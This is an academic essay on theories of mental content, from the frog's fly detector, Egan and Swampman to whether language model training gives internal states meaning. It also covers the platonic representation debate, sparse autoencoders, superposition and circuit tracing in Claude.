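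A more radical view is that there is no fact of the matter about what the content is. Daniel Dennett thought this kind of indeterminacy harmless. Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that the indeterminacy in the frog's case resembles vagueness and is no more worrying, and that there are good reasons to think it doesn't spread to human beliefs. Indeterminacy would also explain why philosophers have disagreed about frogs for so long. Artiga objects that it probably would spread to many human states below the level of belief, and that this conflicts with how cognitive scientists describe those states. The strength of this objection depends on the case for taking those descriptions literally.

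### Content as the scientist's gloss

In a precis of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan denies that calling a state a representation presupposes any special relation between the state and what it is about. On her view, the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. She does not deny that the states themselves exist. Orlandi (2026), in a review of the book, describes the position as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism, the view that talk of representations is a useful fiction.

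Egan holds that a complete theory of a mental capacity specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the steps and structures that compute it, and what the internal states reliably correlate with in normal surroundings. Content belongs to a "gloss", her term for what scientists add to connect the theory to their original question. A theory of the frog would say how its visual system transforms patterns of light, how the resulting state moves the tongue, and that flies make up 60% of what triggers that state. That would explain why the frog snaps, why it thrives and why it sometimes catches a speck. A scientist interested in feeding may call the state a fly detector, and one interested in vision may call it a motion detector, but neither name adds to the explanation.

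*Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk, *Philosophy of Science*, 2025) sets out and replies to Egan's argument that content is not explanatory. Egan argues that explanatory content would have to pass two tests, and that content fails both. Scientists would have to use it to distinguish one kind of state from another, so that a change in content would be a change in the system, and it would have to be determined by a natural relation rather than the scientist's convenience. Heemskerk accepts the tests but argues that content passes them in Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of how monkeys recognise faces.

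Chang and Tsao described each face with fifty numbers. Twenty-five described its shape, such as the height of the eyes and the width of the face, and the other twenty-five described its appearance apart from shape, such as skin texture. They found that each face cell in effect calculates a dot product, multiplying each number by a corresponding weight and adding up the results. For example, if a face were described by just two numbers, a shape value of 3 and an appearance value of 5, a cell with weights 2 and 0 would respond with 2 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 6, and a cell with weights 0 and 2 would respond with 0 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 10.

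Both cells compute the same kind of function, but Chang and Tsao sorted the cells into two types by whether they responded mainly to shape or to appearance. Heemskerk concludes that they distinguished the cells by content. Someone could object that cells with different weights compute different functions, but Heemskerk answers that no mathematical principle determines the weights. Researchers find the weights by seeing which aspects of a face a cell responds to, and without that information we would learn little from the numbers about how the monkey recognises anyone.

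Heemskerk argues from limits within the system that a natural relation settles the content. A state can represent only what the earlier stages can detect and the later stages can decode, however much more an experimenter could extract from it. If the content of the shape cells changed to something the later stages could not use in the same way, the monkey would either stop recognising faces or have to recognise them differently. Heemskerk applies the same limits to the word "face". Chang and Tsao never gave it a technical definition, so saying that these cells represent faces is only what Egan would call a gloss. The limits also support a modest reading of the frog example. Heemskerk remarks that flies may improve a toad's chances of feeding, although the toad can decode only the presence of little black dots.

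This reply works well against the claim that mathematics alone distinguishes the states scientists care about, but less well against Egan's whole position. She already allows a theory to include facts about what internal states go with, and the relation between a cell and the shape of a face could be one of them. Heemskerk answers that there are too many such facts, since faces also go with hands, and that detection and decoding pick out the few that matter. But Egan could accept that selection and still ask why we should call the result content. Detecting and decoding do not by themselves make a cell's response right or wrong, so error still seems to require something like a function. The evidence is also incomplete. Chang and Tsao showed that experimenters could reconstruct a face from about 200 cells, but Heemskerk acknowledges that whether the brain decodes the cells in the same way needs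 further testing.

Egan is a realist about vehicles but a pragmatist about content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call these positions "uneasy bedfellows". Researchers often find a vehicle by looking for something that varies with a supposed content. If their choice of content depends on their interests, their choice of which neurons to group together as a vehicle may too.

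### What researchers mean by "representation"

Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argue in *Neural Representations Observed* that experiments have already settled whether brains contain representations, because neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate them. For a sensory state to count as a representation, they require that it carry information about something outside the system, that a range of similar states map onto a range of similar external conditions, and that the system use these states to guide behaviour. They say that experiments have shown all of this many times, and that neuroscientists already agree that such signals are representations. Even if they are right, these criteria don't determine whether the frog's state represents flies or small dark moving things, because it carries information about both and guides behaviour towards both.

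Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested how researchers use the word "representation". They sent 14,338 emails, mostly to academics in the United States, and also advertised the survey online. 736 people completed it, and they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. A very large majority in each discipline said that cognition involves representations.

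Each participant read four short descriptions of experiments in which brain activity responded to pictures, for example of faces. They then rated six statements about the activity on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). The statements were that the activity represented the picture, was about it, identified it, carried information about it, responded to it and processed it. In three of the four descriptions, the researchers varied one detail between participants.

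The neuroscientists and psychologists readily agreed that the activity responded to the picture, and on the whole they agreed that it processed the picture and carried information about it. Their average answer to whether it represented the picture was close to "neither agree nor disagree". Most answers clustered around the middle, rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement.

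Whether the activity came from a single neuron or a whole brain area made almost no difference to participants' answers. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" if the area responded only to faces than if it also responded to houses, but for neuroscientists the difference was too small to count. Telling participants that the area belonged to a larger network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on whether they said it represented faces, which is striking if you think that a state needs a consumer. In the last description, an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject the suggestion that it had misrepresented the house.

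Favela and Machery conclude that these scientists' concept of representation is imprecise and may not distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke. In their *Reply to Ben Baker*, they say more bluntly that the scientists "do not really know what 'representation' means". They suggest that researchers make the concept more precise or stop using it.

The answers to the last description can be read another way. A scientist who hears that a "face area" has responded to a house may conclude that it isn't just a face area. That would be a sensible view about what the area responds to, not a sign of confusion about error. Philosophers who side with Neander say something similar about the frog and the speck.

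Richmond (2023), in a commentary with the same title as the original paper, makes a broader objection. The survey tests whether scientists can sort brain activity into representations and everything else, but a concept can be useful in other ways. Engineers model traffic using the mathematics of fluids. If a survey asked them whether traffic is a fluid, their hesitation wouldn't show that the concept was useless to them. To find out whether "representation" is useful, we would have to study what scientists can predict or explain with it. Richmond's point weakens the case for abandoning the word. It also weakens any argument that brains must contain representations because neuroscientists constantly mention them, since the fluid model is useful to engineers even though traffic isn't a fluid.

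Favela and Machery later added a third option, which is to understand why an imprecise concept has been so useful. In a discussion titled *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Favela compares the word with "gene", whose looseness may help different kinds of biologists talk to one another. He still says he would prefer to get rid of "representation".

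### What each choice commits an investigator to claim

So what someone claims when they say what an internal state means depends on which account they have in mind. The frog example shows how much these claims can differ.

| | What the frog's state means | Snapping at a speck | What the investigator has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dretske (1986)** | nothing determinate, if the response is innate | no clear error | that learning gave the state the function of indicating something |
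| **Millikan** | there is a fly (strictly, food) there | the state is false | what the consumer is for, and what explains its past successes |
| **Neander** | there is a small dark moving thing there | the state is true | what selection shaped the producer to respond to |
| **Shea (2007)** | there is a fly there | the state is false | what Millikan requires, and that the state raises the probability of a fly |
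| **Shea (2018)** | there is a fly there | the state is false | what the system's task is, why it came to perform it, and which relation it exploits |
| **Planer and Godfrey-Smith** | no single answer | wrong about flies, right about small dark moving things | which relation the report describes |
| **Egan** | whatever suits the purpose of the explanation | depends on the gloss | how the mechanism works and what its states go with |

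Suppose someone moves the frog to a tank that contains only specks. Its visual system and tongue work exactly as before. Millikan would say that all of its states are now false, while Neander would say that they are all true. For Egan, a biologist explaining why the frog was starving might find it helpful to say that it kept mistaking specks for flies, but this would not be a further discovery about the frog. No recording made in the tank could show which of them was right. To support the claim that the state still means "fly", an investigator would need evidence about the pond and about what snapping did for the frogs that lived there.

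## Deciding what training has given a model's states the function of doing

A language model's past is much easier to study than a frog's. The model's developers can keep every text they trained it on and save copies of its weights during training, while nobody recorded which snaps fed the frog's ancestors. The model's past helps explain what its states mean only if content depends on history and training is the right kind of history.

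### Swampman and his digital twin

The American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning struck a swamp and, by coincidence, produced an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman would talk just as Davidson did. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the usual teleosemantic view his parts have no functions and his brain states have no content. Many people find it very hard to accept the implication that he has no belief about spring when he says "spring is coming".

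The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies to the Swampman objection. Neander argued that because things that look designed nearly always have functions, we mistakenly attribute functions to a creature that exists by coincidence. On her view, content depends on history, as being someone's offspring does. David Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a claim about what content is in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman doesn't refute it. Bence Nanay drops the history and makes a part's function depend on what would contribute to the organism's fitness.

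Shea takes a middle position, which Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recommend for artificial systems. On this view, Swampman's states have no settled content when he first appears. They begin to acquire it once he has acted, received feedback and developed stable ways of responding that work. Language models did not evolve either, but Shea holds that learning or design can supply the functions that evolution supplies in animals.

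In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; revised for publication in 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same reasoning to a "Swamp LLM", a model whose random starting weights happen to match a trained model's exactly. It would produce the same text as the trained model, but they hold that its states would have no content, because nothing in its past makes one output a success and another a failure. Even a short period of training would start to change that. If they are right, nobody could tell from a model's weights alone what its states mean, or whether they mean anything.

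### What gradient descent retains

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss. Unlike natural selection, which works on a population, it usually works on a single network with no rivals or offspring.

Some philosophers think selection doesn't require copying. Justin Garson argues that it is enough if some items persist and others disappear because of what they do, as may happen to connections in a growing brain. Gradient descent is not quite like that either, since it calculates which variation would help without first trying it out. But we can still explain why the network now responds as it does by what such responses did to the loss, and this seems to be what matters for functions.

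Suppose a model has a state that is active when the text names a French city, and a later layer uses it. After "She took the train from Lyon to the capital," the state raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.1 to 0.4. If "Paris" does come next, the loss is 1.3 bits instead of 3.3. Training will tend to strengthen both the weights that produce the state and the weights that use it. If no path led from the state to the model's output, changing the state could not change the loss, and backpropagation would not adjust the weights to build it. A useless state can still arise as a by-product of weights that do something useful.

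In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) accept the analogy with evolution and take the function of a configuration of weights to be its role in reducing the loss. Coelho Mollo and Millière call it "less clear" that training is the relevant kind of selection, but think one can argue that it is, at least to the extent that other human artefacts undergo selection. Gradient descent seems to me at least as good a source of functions as the urns in Skyrms's model, which also kept whatever had worked. It is harder to say what gradient descent selects states for, because the first stage of training measures success by how well the model predicts text.

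### A success condition made of text

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no Chinese could learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each entry would lead only to more unfamiliar symbols. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated this worry by imagining a very clever octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers the islanders itself. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to have meaning only for the people who read them.

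On Millikan's rule, a state's content is whatever explains its past successes. A state that helps to predict the next token succeeds when that token comes next, and facts about the text seem to explain those successes well enough. This makes it difficult for a teleosemantic theory to give the state content about the world. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it hard to see a function in word prediction that involves the world in the way content requires.

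Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a state can have a further function, which it performs by helping to predict tokens, just as the frog's visual system detects objects by responding to light. They first argue that a model's states can carry information about things it has never encountered, because the world affected what people wrote in the training text. Most people have had no contact with enriched uranium either, but their thoughts are about uranium because of what others have told them. *Understanding AI* (2024) similarly compares all human text to a huge mirror of the world, from which models extract its structure.

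This seems right, but it doesn't establish much, because every effect carries information about its causes. The same text also carries information about its writers' spelling habits. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a state needs the function of carrying its information, and they offer two ways it could get that function.

Their more tentative argument concerns pre-training, the first stage, when the model learns only to predict text. People can describe the same fact in a vast number of ways, so tracking the fact takes less capacity than memorising the descriptions. Suppose a model has to connect each of 1,000 French towns with 50 things that texts say about places in France, such as the currency and the language. Learning every pair separately takes 50,000 connections. With one intermediate state for "French town", it takes 1,000 connections into the state and 50 out of it.

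That is a good reason to expect such a state, but the saving is the same whether we describe the state as tracking a country or a group of words. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and developed states that track the board. They think pre-training probably gives states content about the world only in limited domains like this one. But a record of legal play never misdescribes the board, so the network's training included no case where being wrong about the board would have been more useful for prediction than being right.

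### Ratings, tasks and tools

Coelho Mollo and Millière put more weight on training after pre-training. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If they prefer true answers, training favours internal states that help the model give them. Success then depends on facts about the world, and a state can have the function of tracking some fact even if the model still often gets it wrong.

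Grindrod objects that models get most of their abilities from pre-training, so it would be odd if "a relatively marginal procedure" determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate matters, since very simple animals have states with content. I think this answers the objection as he stated it, but a related one remains. Most of a model's states probably arise in pre-training, and it is unclear why they should acquire a new function if later training leaves them as they were.

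A penguin's flippers descend from wings that had the function of flight, but they no longer have that function. On one account, a part's function depends on recent selection, including selection that only keeps the part from deteriorating. Later training could likewise give a state from earlier training a new function, if it would have weakened the state had the state not contributed to true answers. This requires evidence about the particular state, because developers could have rewarded accuracy at some point in training without affecting that state in this way.

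Human ratings also bring back the problem of the frog's retina. Judges reward answers that they believe to be true, and in many systems the immediate reward comes from another model that predicts their ratings. A state might therefore have the function of tracking what judges will approve of. Judges who check carefully rarely approve false answers or reject true ones, and one could argue that in those cases training rewarded approval as a means to truth. But training also rewards popular mistakes when the judges share them.

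Training on tasks depends less on anyone's opinion. If a model writes a program and the reward depends on whether the program runs correctly, a persuasive description of a broken program gets no reward. The same is true when a model uses a search tool or a booking system and the reward depends on what the tool returns or whether the booking goes through. The success condition is then outside the model's text, although it may concern only the computer that runs the test.

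Adding a camera or a body to a model does not by itself give its states content about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, in which a language model breaks an instruction into steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model's weights, so the model's states gain no new content from the robot. Coelho Mollo and Millière also doubt that CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, has states about the world, because its training rewarded only matching. Newer robot models are better candidates, since training adjusts them to choose movements that achieve a physical result.

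*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what value this kind of link to the world has if it is not evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that it is. They think a model's states may be like cells in the visual cortex, which can represent edges without understanding anything. A reader commenting on their 2026 blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, compared models to simple feedback controllers, which engineers also tune so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. On a liberal theory such as Artiga's, it may be acceptable to say that the controllers' states represent something too. Anyone who finds that absurd needs a further condition, as Butlin did for the kidney.

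### One state, two readings

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask whether language models represent real things or only the grammar and distribution of words. Suppose the state for French cities is active at "Lyon", "Marseille" and "Nice", and inactive at "Milan". It might represent the cities themselves or only the grammar and distribution of their names.

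The state could stand for the concept of a French city, in which case it would be neither true nor false. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the difference between concepts and whole propositions with a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, which might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". If we assume instead that the state classifies whatever the current word names, it can be wrong, and there are two candidates for its content.

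- **Text reading:** this is a name that texts connect with France.
- **World reading:** the place with this name is in France.

For Lyon, both are true. Now imagine a small Swiss town called Montval. In the training text, a hundred passages name its country, and ninety of them wrongly put it in France. If the model gives "France" a probability of 0.9 and "Switzerland" 0.1, its average loss on that word is

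0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

If the model reverses the two probabilities, which would be closer to the truth, its average loss is about 3.0 bits. Pre-training therefore favours a state that is active for Montval. That state is true on the text reading and false on the world reading.

To decide which reading is correct, we need to know what explains the state's past usefulness. Finding the state active at "Montval" doesn't tell us, just as seeing a frog snap at a speck doesn't tell us whether the frog has made a mistake. Turning the state up and finding that "France" becomes more probable doesn't help either, since both readings predict that. In pre-training, the state lowered the loss in the ninety mistaken passages just as it did in true passages about Lyon. Both successes depended on what texts say, which favours the text reading. A defender of the world reading can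 reply that texts mostly connect towns with France because the towns are there, and that Montval is an exception, like the speck. But that explains where the pattern in the text came from, and the state would have been just as useful if the pattern had come from somewhere else.

Further training could change which reading is better supported, and an experiment could test whether it had. The experimenter would train two copies of the pre-trained model on a set of towns that most texts put in the wrong country, leaving out Montval. One copy would be rewarded for answers that match an atlas, and the other for answers that match the majority of texts. The original text contains clues about Montval, such as prices in Swiss francs and the ten correct passages. If the state becomes inactive for Montval in the first copy but not in the second, training has made the state respond to whatever clues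 go with a town's real location. The state would still be tracking a pattern in text, though a subtler one, as a defender of the text reading could point out. But training would have favoured that pattern because it helped the model get locations right, and Neander gives the same sort of reason for saying that a frog sees objects, not light.

Both readings may also be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their post that a model's contents could be partly or wholly "alien", because its training history differs so much from ours. If the state were also active for Geneva and Quebec City, "in France" would be a poor description of it on any theory. "A place where people write in French" might be better, and other states may have no short description in English.

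### Whether agreement between models is evidence about the world

Comparing models trained on different material might seem to remove the need to consider their training history. If a model trained only on text and one trained only on pictures organise things in the same way, perhaps that is because both have captured the world behind the text and pictures. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of things outside it.

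They measured agreement between the two kinds of model as follows.

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. Run the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model, so that each picture and each caption has a vector.
3. For each picture, list the ten others whose vectors are nearest. Do the same for its caption.
4. Count how many picture–caption pairs appear on both lists, divide by ten, and average over all 1,024 pairs.

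The two models can use different codes because the method never compares a picture's vector directly with a caption's. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more closely with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or 1.6 shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong agreement. The score is well above chance, since two unrelated sets of vectors would score about 0.01 (10/1,023).

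Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Their argument assumes a world of separate events, each with exactly one picture and one description. Certain learning methods make the similarity of two observations match, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often they occur close together than chance would predict. If two events occur together four times as often as chance would predict, so do their pictures and their descriptions, and both models learn the same similarity, log₂ 4 = 2. Huh and colleagues present this as an idealisation, since real captions leave things out and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". More detailed captions produced closer agreement, which fits the argument.

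In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that model size distorts such comparisons. Some measures that compare the whole arrangement of vectors give unrelated models a higher score the more dimensions their vectors have relative to the number of examples. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their best match is higher by chance alone.

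To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and repeated the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. This gave them a threshold τ that unrelated models would exceed at most 5% of the time. They rescaled each score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ) and counted anything below the threshold as zero. Over 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its score on one standard measure of the whole arrangement fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Models increasingly agree about which things are close to each other, but not about how far apart they are. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say it refines the Platonic one without refuting it.

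Even the weaker finding depends on how researchers measure it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the link with language ability weakens as the sample grows from about a thousand pairs towards a million. This is partly because ten neighbours are a much smaller share of a larger sample, and *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) notes that agreement stays stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion. Using one caption per picture can also distort the results. In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), a small sentence model scored higher on single captions than every language model of 7 billion parameters. After a correction for what single captions miss, it fell behind every model in one family of language models on one dataset.

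Landau and Keren argue that even if the agreement is real and grows with ability, it wouldn't settle what the models represent. The measures show that two systems arrange their states similarly, but Fodor's disjunction problem applies to the arrangement just as it does to a single state. A text model might put Lyon near Marseille because similar words surround the two names, and a vision model might put them together because their streets look alike. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that models can share a geometry without being sensitive to the same property. Similarly, two frogs from the same pond would have almost perfectly matching states, but Millikan and Neander would still disagree about what those states represent.

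Agreement across pictures and text is still some evidence that a structure isn't just a quirk of one model or of written language. But it doesn't show that the models are correct. If the text model and the vision model both put Montval among the French towns, their agreement would count in favour of convergence even if they were wrong. The Swamp LLM is an extreme case, because it would agree perfectly with its trained twin even though, on a historical theory, only the twin's states would have content.

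Landau and Keren doubt that it makes sense to assess content without reference to a task. They recommend asking what a state contributes to a model's success or failure at a particular task, and which later components use it. For the French state, that means finding the layers that read it and checking whether they use it only to predict words that go with "France" or also to do something that works only if the town is really in France.

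## Finding the part of a network that carries content, and the parts that read it

In the Montval example, someone had already found the state for French cities. But the parts of a language model aren't labeled, so anyone who wants to know what a state means must first decide which aspect of a layer's long vector is the state. The word "feature" can hide this step. Williams and colleagues note that researchers sometimes use it for something inside a network and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone who reports a "bridge feature" still has to say which thing inside the network is the vehicle and why its content is the bridge.

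### Neurons, directions and subspaces

The simplest candidate is a single unit, called a neuron. Early work on networks that classify pictures suggested that some neurons stood for visible properties such as red or a vertical edge. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the units researchers had hoped for as a single correct set that leaves nothing out and whose members do not divide into smaller units. Neither neurons nor attention heads, the separate components of a layer's attention, met this standard.

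Another candidate is a direction in the space of possible vectors. A dot product, the calculation that Chang and Tsao found in monkeys' face cells, measures how far a vector points in a direction. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), the vector (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the vector (4, −3) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0. The score depends on both numbers, so someone who studied each number separately could miss the direction. In the residual stream, the individual numbers have no special status. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the whole space can be rotated, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

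Directions also allow superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer has only two numbers but must record whether a passage contains French, German or Spanish. It can use three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. For a French passage, the vector is the French arrow, which scores 1 in its own direction and −0.5 in each of the others. Units that replace negative scores with zero then give the correct result of 1, 0 and 0. If the passage mixes French and German, the vector is the sum of their arrows, and French and German each score only 0.5. If it contains all three languages, the arrows sum to zero. The scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together.

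How many features a layer can hold therefore depends on what reads it. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a layer needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as fast as k² if a single linear reader is to recover every combination of k active features. With a more elaborate decoder, the number can grow roughly in proportion to k. So a researcher's program may be able to extract a feature that the network's next layer can't. Baker and colleagues describe this as the difference between having information and having it in a usable format.

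Some contents may need several dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and colleagues, who found that in the small model GPT-2, the vectors for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and those for the months lie roughly on another. If a model used the circle to work out what day comes three days after Friday, the days would form an "organized" set of signs in Planer and Godfrey-Smith's sense. But GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 such questions about days correctly, so the circular arrangement alone doesn't show that the model uses it. In two larger models, transplanting just the circular part of the vector from one prompt to another had most of the effect of transplanting the whole layer. This is better evidence that the models use the circle, although it doesn't show that they calculate with it.

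### How a sparse autoencoder works

When nobody has a list of a network's features, researchers need a method for finding candidates. The most common is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each of another network's vectors from a few components.

1. Researchers record the vector x that the model computes at one layer, for hundreds of millions of tokens or more.
2. An encoder computes an activation for each feature, z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc). Each feature has its own list of weights and a constant, and in the simplest version σ replaces negative totals with zero.
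3. A decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each feature has a direction, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the features' activations.
4. Training adjusts all these weights to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term of the autoencoder's loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the activations, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. This term penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. If the squared error is 0.5, three features have activations of 2, 1 and 1, and λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.9. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

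The list of features, called a dictionary, is usually much longer than the vector. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for a model whose vectors have 2,304 numbers. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it, and many features seem to have a clear theme, such as DNA sequences or legal terms. But the loss doesn't depend on themes, or on what later layers do with the vector. The method relies on the hope that the dictionary with the lowest loss divides up the vectors the same way the network does.

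### Reading and writing in the residual stream

Producers and consumers are easier to look for than vehicles, because a transformer's design determines which parts can affect which others. Elhage and colleagues described the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself.

An attention head compares the vector at the current position with the vector at each earlier position and decides how much weight to give each one. It reads a small part of each vector, often 64 or 128 numbers, averages these parts using the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In symbols, the head adds

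Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

at position i, where Aᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to position j, W_V determines what it reads and W_O determines where it writes. The choice of where to look is thus separate from the choice of what to copy. The neurons in the feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. Each scores the vector against its own reading direction, and if the result is high enough, it adds its own writing direction to the stream.

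Because reading and writing are both linear, we can calculate how strongly one component reads another. Suppose an early neuron writes in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A later neuron with reading weights (0.6, 0.8) receives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 from it, while one with weights (0.8, −0.6) receives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Both later neurons are downstream of the early one, but only the first reads it directly. Elhage and colleagues call these products "virtual weights". A component can therefore be downstream of a state without being its consumer, though a layer in between could still pass the information on in another form.

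The 2021 paper studied only very small models, with at most two layers and no feed-forward neurons, but it found a clear case of sending and receiving. Given "Aunt Sally" earlier in a text and then "Aunt" again, such a model predicts "Sally". A head in the first layer adds to each token's position a record of the token before it, so the position of "Sally" carries the record "preceded by Aunt". When "Aunt" appears again, a head in the second layer attends to the position whose record matches it and copies the token there. The second head's success depends on that record being right. Training adjusted both heads to reduce the same loss, so if training can supply functions, the two heads have matching ones.

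The stream is passive, much as blood is, which makes it a better vehicle by Planer and Godfrey-Smith's standards than a neuron's own activity. But it's crowded. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. Some components also seem to erase what others write. A state in the stream may therefore have many producers, and its consumers read it along with everything else that overlaps with their reading directions.

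### From Dallas to Austin

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced producers and consumers in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, which replaces the feed-forward neurons with a "transcoder". A transcoder learns to reproduce the output of the feed-forward layers from their input, whereas an autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives. Each transcoder feature reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and all later ones.

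For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, whose arrows show how much each active feature contributes to others. The size of an arrow is the source's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the target. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6. Each weight is the sum of all the direct paths through the stream and the attention heads, much like a virtual weight.

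Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a transcoder with 30 million features to study how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They sorted the active features into groups by hand and found the following steps.

1. Features active for "Dallas" activate features associated with Texas.
2. Features active for "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital.
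3. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together activate features that favour "Austin".

The Dallas features produce the network's internal state for Texas, and the "say Austin" features use it. The network also has a route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses this state.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the internal state for Texas can combine with a separate request for a capital, as the bee's scent state combines with its memory of where flowers are. Substituting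 features for some places that were not American states worked only when the researchers made the new features unusually strong, so the later features may be adapted to American states.

A producer and its consumer can also work at different points in a text. When Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break before it, and they helped determine the line's last word. The researchers could affect that word by changing these features at the line break, but not at other positions. This resembles a message to a later self. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

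Claude's parts are easier to trace than a brain's. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, without the loops Brette stresses, and researchers can measure every activation and repeat any experiment exactly. But the clean division in the Dallas example comes partly from the method. The "Dallas" and "Texas" groups are sets of features in a fitted replacement model, not components that Anthropic's engineers built, and the same layers of Claude do many other things with the same vector. The network also shares the brain's problem that nearly every part both reads and writes.

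The tracing is also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues judged that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, so for "Aunt Sally" the graph shows only that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" had appeared before. It also needs "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Shi and colleagues note that in an 18-layer test model, 39% of the influence running from the prompt to the output passed through these nodes, which nobody can interpret.

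### Features that split and absorb one another

A larger dictionary often divides a feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call splitting. In one case, a feature for base64 text became three, including one for letters and another for digits. The larger dictionary may capture finer detail in the network. In a more extreme case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude twelve prompts that it completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. The features for these prompts became narrower as the transcoder got larger.

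The loss can favour splitting features even when there is no finer detail to find. In work that Shi and colleagues review, Makelov and colleagues created data from two underlying features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, for a wide range of sparsity penalties. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. In a small network trained on a simple task, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if it was weak. So simple cases may have a stable number of features, but a researcher who picks the wrong penalty won't find it.

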